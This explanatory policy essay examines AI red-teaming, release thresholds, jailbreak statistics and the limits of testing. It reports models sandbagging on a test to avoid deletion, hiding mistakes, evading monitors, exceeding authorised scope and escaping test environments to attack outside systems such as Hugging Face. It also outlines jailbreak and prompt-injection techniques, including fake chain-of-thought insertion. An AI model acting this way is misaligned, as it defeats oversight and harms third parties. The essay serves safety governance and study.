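Uninvited testers who attack a released model usually break the company's terms of use, so the company could close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024, researchers proposed a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish people who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Without that promise, people who don't mind breaking the rules may be the most willing to look for flaws.

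The code bans retaliation against independent evaluators who test a model after release, but only if they meet certain conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, put the public at significant risk or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. These conditions are sensible, but someone testing whether a model gives dangerous advice could find it hard to judge what counts as a "significant risk to public safety".

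The protection has two gaps. It appears in the rules on monitoring models after release, and Appendix 3 has no equivalent for testers before release, whose rights depend mostly on their contracts. It also covers evaluators the company selects under its own published criteria, so it does not clearly cover an ordinary customer who happens to find a jailbreak and writes about it.

Bug bounties fill part of the second gap, but their terms vary. Meta promises legal protection to researchers who act in good faith and follow all its rules. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects notice. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biological questions, but a confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. xAI's programme excludes the behaviour of its models, so a jailbreak would not qualify.

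### Two reports of "no serious finding"

Two hypothetical outside teams test whether the same model can help with cyber attacks. Team A has three days with the version the public will get. Team B has four weeks with a version without safeguards, plus hacking tools and a large computing budget. Both report "no serious finding", and a system card could summarise the two results in the same words.

Team A made 400 attempts to get harmful help, and the model refused or gave useless answers every time. This supports only the narrow claim that the safeguards resisted these testers and techniques for three days. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 400 failures would still be consistent with a success rate as high as about one in 130, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts could expect seven or eight successes. A technique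 that Team A never tried might work far more often.

Three days is also short for this kind of work. UK AISI spent more than two days on Fable 5 before its jailbreak sometimes worked on longer tasks. Team A might have stopped just as it was beginning to make progress.

Team A's report does not show that the model is bad at hacking, since refusals and filters may have hidden what it can do.

Team B gave the model realistic tasks, let it retry them many times and had experienced hackers judge the results. The team concluded that the model added little to the tools attackers already have. This supports a claim about what the model can do. If Team B is right, a jailbreak would give an attacker little of value, so the quality of the safeguards matters much less for this risk.

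The claim covers cyber attacks but not biological weapons, and it depends on how well Team B's tools and skills matched those of real attackers. Better tools or further training could make it out of date. Team B also learned nothing about whether the safeguards work, because the version it tested had none.

If Team B had found that the model could break into well-defended networks, safety would depend on the safeguards, and the only evidence about those would be Team A's three days of testing. The company would then need a second long test, by testers who knew how the safeguards worked and with the safeguards on.

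## What the results must show before release

Even a thorough red team only produces a finding, and what the developer must do with it depends on the rule it works under. Suppose testers discover that a model will help an amateur break into a hospital's network. Some texts only make the developer disclose this. Others make it repair the safeguards, and a few would stop the release. The texts use four rules:

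- Test and report: the developer discloses its tests or their results, and releases the model when it likes.
- Fix what is found: the developer must also reduce the risks, but the text does not say how far.
- The developer's own criteria: the developer writes down what residual risk it would accept, and holds the model back if the risk is greater.
- A stated pass mark: somebody else sets a score that the model has to reach.

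Among the major texts, only China's set a pass mark. The current text is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

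| Rule | Texts | Who decides whether the result is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Test and report | Executive Order 14110 (revoked); White House commitments of 2023; laws of California, New York and Illinois; voluntary government testing in the United States and Britain | Nobody has to decide |
| Fix what is found | EU AI Act, Article 55; Hiroshima code; Japan's red-teaming guide; South Korea's AI Basic Act; White House Accord of 2026 | The developer, with a regulator behind it in the EU and South Korea |
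| The developer's own criteria | EU code of practice, Commitment 4; Seoul commitments; companies' safety frameworks | The developer |
| A stated pass mark | China's GB/T 45654-2025 and TC260-003 | The standard sets the score, and the provider can run the test |

Some of the rows overlap. California's law sets no bar of its own, but the state can sue a developer that breaks a promise in its framework not to release a model above some threshold. The release bar that New York dropped would have fit none of the rows, because a court would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable.

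### Commitment 4 of the European code

The most developed version of the "own criteria" rule is Commitment 4 in the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues. Signatories must define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of dangerous ability, for each of the four risks they must all consider. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, signatories may use a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

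In its framework, the company then has to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, estimate when it will reach the next tier, and justify its belief that these criteria keep the risk acceptable.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a sample tier for cyber attack, which a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect the model's weights from theft by most malicious attackers. Before giving outsiders access, it would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the advanced hacking abilities.

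METR warns that the sample safeguards may not be sufficient for their tier, and does not claim that the example as a whole reduces risks to acceptable levels. A framework can include everything the code requires and still set the wrong standard.

When a company compares a model's score with a tier, it has to add a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the test, the test may have missed some of its ability, and attackers may get around the safeguards. Suppose a model solves 42% of the eight-hour challenges, which is below METR's 50% threshold. If better tools had raised an earlier model's score by ten points, the company should treat the new model as if it had reached the tier.

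Gains of that size are realistic. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a software engineering test on which the best outside tools raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The institute later found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test also changes which tasks they can solve. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so two companies with identical scores could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed it.

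A company that judges the risks unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, must act before going further. Besides adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, it may have to keep the model off the market, restrict access, or withdraw a model already on sale. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use.

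The Model Report that goes to the AI Office must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. A company might write that its case depends on nobody finding a jailbreak that works across all biological questions. If someone publishes one six months later, officials can use the company's own statement to argue that its case no longer holds. This requirement is probably the most useful part of the arrangement for a regulator that cannot repeat the tests.

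Commitment 4 has no exception for competition. If a company considers its model's risks unacceptable, a rival's release of a similar model does not permit it to go ahead. Rival models can still affect whether the company judges those risks acceptable, because the code lists the abilities of other models on the market among the things a company can study when it analyses a risk. The company could argue that its model adds little danger when people can already get the same help elsewhere.

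The code explicitly applies that reasoning in one place, where it exempts a model from all its protections against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. The argument is weaker for release, because if five developers each reason that they add only a little to what the other four offer, every release makes the next one easier to justify.

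### What companies do at a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for each kind of severe risk it tracks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI may release a model at either level once it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of this approach to California's law and the European code.

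The April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

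Under the 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before general release. In the February 2025 edition, the company cautioned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This caveat is looser than OpenAI's exception because it does not require a rival to have released anything dangerous.

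In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. The version in force since February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports.

The three companies all worry that if a careful developer stops, it will only lose its customers to a careless one. This is a serious argument when the rival's model is already available and equally dangerous, because holding back then protects almost nobody. It is much less convincing before the rival has released anything, because the rival may also be watching its competitors, and each company's exception gives the others reason to expect that company not to stop.

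OpenAI's conditions are the best of the three on this point. They require a specific event and a public admission, so outsiders would at least know the company had lowered its standard. A test based on who has a "significant lead" is harder to check because developers don't know exactly what their competitors have in training.

All three companies have signed the European code, whose rule on accepting risk has no such exception. A company that invoked its own exception for a model sold in Europe would still have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable.

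### China's pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft it.

| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 |
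| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Only the 90% figure appears in the standard's main text. The two refusal rates, the question banks and the sample sizes are in an appendix of reference methods, although the 2024 document had all of them in its main text.

A provider first writes a main bank of test questions, with at least 50 on each of 17 political and discrimination risks, such as inciting separatism or demeaning people for their health, and at least 20 on each of 14 other risks, such as infringing copyright or damaging someone's reputation. It updates the bank at least once a month. The provider then puts 1,000 randomly drawn questions to the model, and people review the answers. The model passes this review if at least 900 answers are acceptable. Software also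 checks a sample of at least 1,000.

The two refusal tests check for opposite failures, which is the best feature of the design. A model that refused everything would pass one and fail the other. The questions a model should answer cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. A developer that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests doesn't show how often it refuses questions it should answer.

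These tests measure how often a service gives objectionable answers to a known kind of question, not what the model can do. None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons or hacking. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to models that could write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, or copy themselves, but it did not require the question banks to cover any of these abilities.

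The tests do not involve an attacker either. A provider can pass without anyone rephrasing a refused question, and NIST would class this as model testing rather than red teaming. The standard calls for providers to watch for hostile inputs once a service is running, but that is a separate duty with no pass mark.

A model can also pass on average while failing completely on one subject. Suppose a bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse includes 20 about terrorism, the required minimum. A random sample of 300 would include about 12 of those, and the pass mark allows 15 wrong answers. A model that answered every question about terrorism and refused all the others would therefore usually pass. The scoring also gives every failure equal weight, whether the answer promotes a massacre or insults somebody's home province.

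The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, which makes it easy to train the model on the questions in its final assessment.

The pass mark is also somewhat flexible. Under the 2024 document, a provider does the assessment itself or hires an agency, and submits it when registering a service with the authorities. If the model misses a requirement, the provider can report that the result "does not conform", describe what it has tried and explain how it plans to comply later. The assessment then concludes that the service partly meets the requirements, and the document does not require officials to reject it. In a note to the English translation of the 2025 standard, CSET questions whether the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

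Still, a fixed score has an advantage over the European code, because a company can't quietly loosen the standard when a launch is late, and an inspector can repeat the sampling and count the answers. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for ordinary offensive content, where a few bad answers in a hundred do limited harm, but it is a poor one for weapons, where a single useful answer can be enough to cause serious harm.

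### What 300 failed attacks prove

If a red team makes 300 separate attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail, the true success rate may be zero, or it may be small enough for the testers to have missed it.

Call the chance that any one attempt succeeds *p*. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)^300. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

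(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%.

If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For large samples with no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

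At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts could expect about 100 successes. A popular chatbot receives far more messages than that, so a model that resisted all 300 test attacks could still give many harmful answers. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in 10,000, the red team would need about 30,000 failures in a row, which is feasible with software but not for experts working by hand.

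Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the 300 attempts are independent and that attackers will make the same kinds of attempts. Suppose the team tried 30 techniques with ten prompts each. If a technique tends to work or fail regardless of wording, the team has closer to 30 observations than 300. With 30 failures, the upper bound on the share of techniques that work is nearly 10%. That figure would also be misleading if attackers used techniques unlike those the team chose.

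Real attackers also adapt, learning from a refusal which wording to avoid and from a partial answer where to push. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a chatbot refuses a request from UK AISI's testers, who then use an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produces a recipe for a lethal mixture. It would have been a mistake to count the early failed attempts as evidence of safety, because they were part of the search.

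Success can then become much more frequent. An attacker who fails 1,000 times before finding a universal jailbreak, then uses it for the other 9,000 attempts, could get thousands of harmful answers instead of the 100 that the calculation suggested, and could post the method online. A red team that made the same attempts but stopped after 300 would have reported no successes.

The developer can also adapt, by closing an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts or blocking a technique soon after noticing it, so an attacker may never get 10,000 attempts. A developer that relies on this has to test its monitoring as well as its refusals, because the 300 failed prompts are no evidence of how quickly anyone would have noticed them.

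### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI reports a different measure, the time its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an improvement from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

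A single figure for a model's resistance to jailbreaks can mislead, because companies protect some subjects much better than others. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models, so more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to effort and investment, such as extra training and separate classifiers that monitor the conversation.

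Results from 2026 are similar. The New York Times reported in May that his team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team's first jailbreak of Fable 5, in June, also took a few hours. These tests show that a skilled team can get past the safeguards of some of the best-defended products in a working day or so, but they covered different models and subjects, so they don't form a trend. Attackers may also come to need less skill. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

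If every system can eventually be jailbroken, "no successful jailbreak" cannot be the standard for release. It would block every release, as Anthropic argued when an export-control directive forced it to withdraw Fable 5. It would also reward weak testing, because testers who stop early are less likely to find a jailbreak. The European code avoids the problem by requiring safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which leaves the company to decide what is sufficient.

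A more workable standard would be a minimum amount of time that experts must need to get past the safeguards against a stated harm. A government might require the safeguards against biological misuse to withstand 40 hours of attack by a specified kind of team that fully knows how the safeguards work. An outside tester could check that. The government would need to revise the number regularly, since testers get faster and their tools improve. Companies would also learn to defend against the methods of the team that tests them.

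Expert hours are also a weak measure because once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it without repeating the work. How much protection seven hours gives therefore depends on how fast the developer reacts. An attacker who needs seven hours may never finish if the company notices the suspicious account within one, but the seven hours hardly matter if the company takes a week.

Developers do not always detect problems quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about its own agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. A sensible pass mark would combine the time needed to break the safeguards with the time the developer needs to detect and repair the break, and would require testing both.

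The pass mark should also depend on what the model can do, since weak safeguards matter little on a model that adds almost nothing to a criminal's existing tools. If anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor users or recall copies, so only a limit on the model's ability would give much protection. Developers can set such a limit by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked for open models of proteins, though further training could undo it.

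### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's own framework faced its hardest test in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September the company confirmed it. A model meets that threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them;
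- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI combined benchmarks with tests by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well again, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the experts' tests, it took control of a computer whose browser had only opened a file.

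The company had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development, pausing certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and not restarting one large training run until 28 August. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, and added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. It expected these measures to interrupt some legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that this could include tasks unrelated to security.

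OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Ordinary users got the model with its safeguards. A small group of testers got access to its advanced hacking abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Under a duty only to test and report, OpenAI could have published the same findings and released the model without delay or restrictions. A duty to fix what it found would have required some repairs, but would not have settled when OpenAI had done enough. The company's own criteria did slow the release and give some users more access than others, but a "Critical" rating led to more safeguards and did not keep the model off the market. The European code requires a company's tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. If Critical is the highest cyber tier OpenAI uses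 for the code, it now needs a higher one.

A pass mark would have been hard to apply. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is below China's 95%, but the Chinese test is easier because it uses plain questions instead of jailbreaks, so Astra might do much better on it. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model does not refuse. When it announced the 91.5% figure, it did not say what rate would have been too low.

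The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is more troubling. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But on 28 September UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

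The two results are consistent because the tests were different, but they show the limits of a test built around the last accident. Training a model to avoid one kind of trouble may not make it cautious in general, so a company needs a safety margin for this when it decides that a risk is acceptable.

Monitoring should have a margin too. OpenAI acknowledged at the release that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company was relying partly on monitors that it knew the model could sometimes evade.

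OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved a public release planned for October after internal tests. Reuters reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. Under a duty only to test and report, OpenAI could have released the model as long as it described the problem accurately. China's question banks would probably have missed the problem, because they test a model's answers to questions rather than its actions as an agent during a task.

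OpenAI therefore used its own judgment to stop a release that other rules would have allowed, at a commercial cost. But it also decided how much reliability was enough and published no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra passed comfortably or only barely a few weeks earlier.

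## Whether the requirement makes releases safer

OpenAI's internal tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but one company's decision does not show that a duty to red-team every frontier model would make releases safer in general. The argument for such a duty depends on four premises:

1. Testers can find the serious dangers in the time they have.
2. A model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.
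3. What the testers find changes the model or the decision to release it.
4. Release is the point at which harm becomes possible.

Little direct evidence supports the argument as a whole. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found limited evidence of how well current methods of managing AI risk work in practice, partly because of a lack of incident reporting. A fair test would compare similar models released with and without red teaming, and developers are unlikely to volunteer for that. There is more evidence on the argument's separate premises, which hold better for some dangers than for others.

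### Finding the dangers in time

The testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer, shows what testers can find before a launch and what they can miss. Sixteen researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks before the product's release in July 2025. VentureBeat reports that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds and that engineers deployed fixes before the launch.

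In May, UK AISI had started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described ways to get malicious content into or out of the product without triggering the filters. Roughly every week, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary attackers before they finished.

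CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and later red-teamed the released version. In its continuing work it found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. But when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. A tester with a fixed deadline might have reported the flaws as harmless before trying the combination.

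UK AISI's work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so some of its findings may also have come too late for a pre-release test. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off evaluations before deployment. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company kept looking for attacks on its Atlas browser agent, and patching them, after release. Anthropic's Fable 5 was tested for thousands of hours before launch, but researchers at Amazon still got past its safeguards within days.

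*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now have far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

Developers hope software can make up for some of the lost time. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. GPT-Red focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or email. One of its attacks inserts a fake entry into another model's chain of thought, so that the model acts as if it had already verified a false claim. GPT-Red also tries many versions of an attack until it finds the most effective one.

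That suits dangers a program can recognise, such as an agent sending a password to a stranger. A program is much less able to judge whether instructions for growing a virus would work. Training against attackers also doesn't make a model behave well when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and described the model as its most robust release. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards still often tried to attack the surrounding security systems.

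The evidence suggests that requiring red teaming makes releases somewhat safer. A few weeks of skilled testing can find serious flaws that a developer would otherwise have released, but it regularly misses others. The test is therefore worth requiring, but passing it doesn't establish that a model is safe.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a long test can mislead if the model behaves differently in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and the external evaluator Apollo Research published a study in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. The result shows that a model can hide an ability, but because the note gave o3 a reason to fail, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

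System cards from 2026 suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests. O'Brien cites UK AISI's results in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it knew about the test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The fall in disclosure is more worrying, because reading a model's chain of thought is one of the main ways developers find out that it suspects a test.

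A model that frequently says it suspects a test causes a different problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered its results unreliable because the model had mentioned being tested so often. Declining was honest, but it left the developer without that outside evidence.

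*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 89% of the time. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

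The ranking is less certain than the general finding, because scores depended partly on which company's model had produced the real conversations. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do this may not do it unprompted, or may behave the same way whether or not it identifies a test.

A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. This behavior would be a false alarm in a sealed test, but it could do real damage if the model mistook a live network for a simulated one.

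A model's ability to recognise tests weakens red teaming more for some dangers than for others. Misuse tests that succeed are still good evidence. If a tester jailbreaks a model and gets a working attack on a bank's computers, the attack works whether or not the model recognised the test. Results are less reliable when a test finds nothing, because the model may have hidden what it can do, and when a test examines how a model behaves on its own. If a model never tries to deceive its supervisors during a test it recognises, that is weak evidence that it won't try in use.

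Deeper access may help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that state-of-the-art tests for loss of human control need access to the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all six models it studied had internal signals that distinguish test prompts from real ones. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing such signals changed how safely a model behaved. Testers could suppress the signals and repeat a test to see whether the result changes. For a closed model, they would need the developer to give them access that most external evaluators don't have.

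A test can also fail to predict how a model will behave in use simply because the model is fine-tuned afterward. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, despite similar benchmark scores. A red team that tested only the original models could not have detected this increase.

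### What happens to the findings

Companies act on many of the flaws that testers report, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Bengio and colleagues record a more important example. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models before releasing them because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, even though the tests had not shown that they would. Schell had feared the opposite response, that people would treat a failed attack as proof of security.

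In these cases the developer could fix the problem and still launch. A finding that threatens the launch date meets more resistance. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

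That account has limits. The reporters saw the messages but did not name the employees, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. The warning was about how OpenAI ran its tests, not about something a red team had found in a model. Still, it suggests that OpenAI fitted its testing to the release schedule, when the results should have helped decide when to release.

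Outside testers have their own reason to avoid conflict with developers. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. A legal duty to use outside testers would help because access would no longer be voluntary, but a developer that could choose its testers could still avoid those who had recommended delaying its previous release.

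Critics who call red teaming "security theater" are right about any test whose result could not have changed anything. Suppose a company has announced a launch for 1 March and receives its outside testers' report on 26 February. It can still block a particular jailbreak, but it can't retrain the model and have it tested again without moving the date. The test may then help the company fix small flaws but be only for show when it comes to large ones. A regulator could check by asking when the company set the launch date, when it received the findings and whether it has ever postponed a release because of one.

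OpenAI could cite the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and its earlier pause in training while preparing GPT-6 Astra. Both delays had a commercial cost, but they came after the Hugging Face attack had drawn public attention to OpenAI's safety record, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tests from that of the publicity. No pre-release testing law forced either decision.

Such delays may be rare because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a cautious developer risks losing customers to a less cautious one. This is the best argument for a legal requirement over a voluntary one, because a duty on all competitors would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. But the law would have to require developers to wait for the results and act on them. If it required only a test, a company that delayed its launch because of a bad result would still lose customers to one that published the same result and launched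 anyway.

### Harm before release

A model that can operate a computer may be able to do damage long before its release. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the live computers that run its service. Tech Policy Press reported that Hugging Face stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that one of its own tests was the source. According to an independent report in September, some of the agents also tried to message Anthropic's Claude and used other AI models to get past a website's bot checks.

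According to DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most advanced systems escaped from test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. OpenAI has the largest known number of troubling incidents. In about a dozen, its models did things like hide their mistakes, move files onto the open internet without permission, or try to breach organisations, including US government websites. These counts depend on both how the models behave and how closely each company has looked.

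Government testers have had trouble too. On 3 August, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation that started on 25 July. The evaluation used controlled networks designed to imitate real ones.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable model with bad aims to cause harm during training or internal tests. His company would benefit from a rule requiring more outside testing at those stages, but the incidents do support his conclusion for autonomous hacking. They do not show that release no longer matters. A developer can shut down a test, but after release, people the developer doesn't know can use the model, and some will try to misuse it. For biological weapons, a test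 before release can still come early enough to prevent harm.

#### Testing before internal use

Employees often use a new model for months before customers do, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training instead of just before launch, since a test that late can't undo anything the model has already done to the company's own network or to outside systems.

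A company could run an earlier test in stages. First, a small team would try the model on computers with no outside connection, to see whether it attempts to escape, hides its actions or exceeds its instructions. If the results were acceptable, a few employees could use it under close monitoring. The company would test it again before letting it work unattended or giving it passwords to important systems. Since training would continue, early results would soon be out of date, and the final model would still need a test before release. This would cost more than a single exercise before launch, but it would cover the period when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

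#### Containing the tests

Red teaming for hacking is hazardous partly because good testers make the model more dangerous by removing its safeguards, giving it tools and letting it try repeatedly. A law that requires thorough elicitation should therefore also require strong containment. Testers need to cut off or filter the model's connections, monitor it in real time, be able to stop it immediately, and know whom to call if it escapes. OpenAI says it plans better monitoring and stop conditions and a clearer process for notifying others of incidents. It also says it will meet national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

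Some developers have been surprisingly relaxed about the risks of testing itself. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios he had worried that unpublished software flaws would be hard to obtain for a hacking test, and that one frontier developer replied that its model could find new ones on the open internet. That would save money, but it would let a model with exceptional hacking ability practise on other people's computers.

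Containment can fail, and even when it works, it may make a test less realistic. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. Chan thinks earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but doubts that people can securely contain something much smarter than they are. A sealed network with no real websites or users may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. Realistic copies of websites and company networks could reduce that problem, but testers should accept some loss of realism when the alternative is giving the model access to strangers' systems.

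### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a day because the product ran on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can publish a corrected version but can't make people use it or delete the copies they already have. Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model, which stops many casual users but not people who have saved a copy.

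Release therefore matters much more for these models than for closed ones, and the case for testing beforehand is stronger. The test also has to be different, because a user can fine-tune the model to undo its refusal training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses, and nobody is monitoring the conversation. Showing that the published version resists jailbreaks is of little use if an attacker can remove that resistance.

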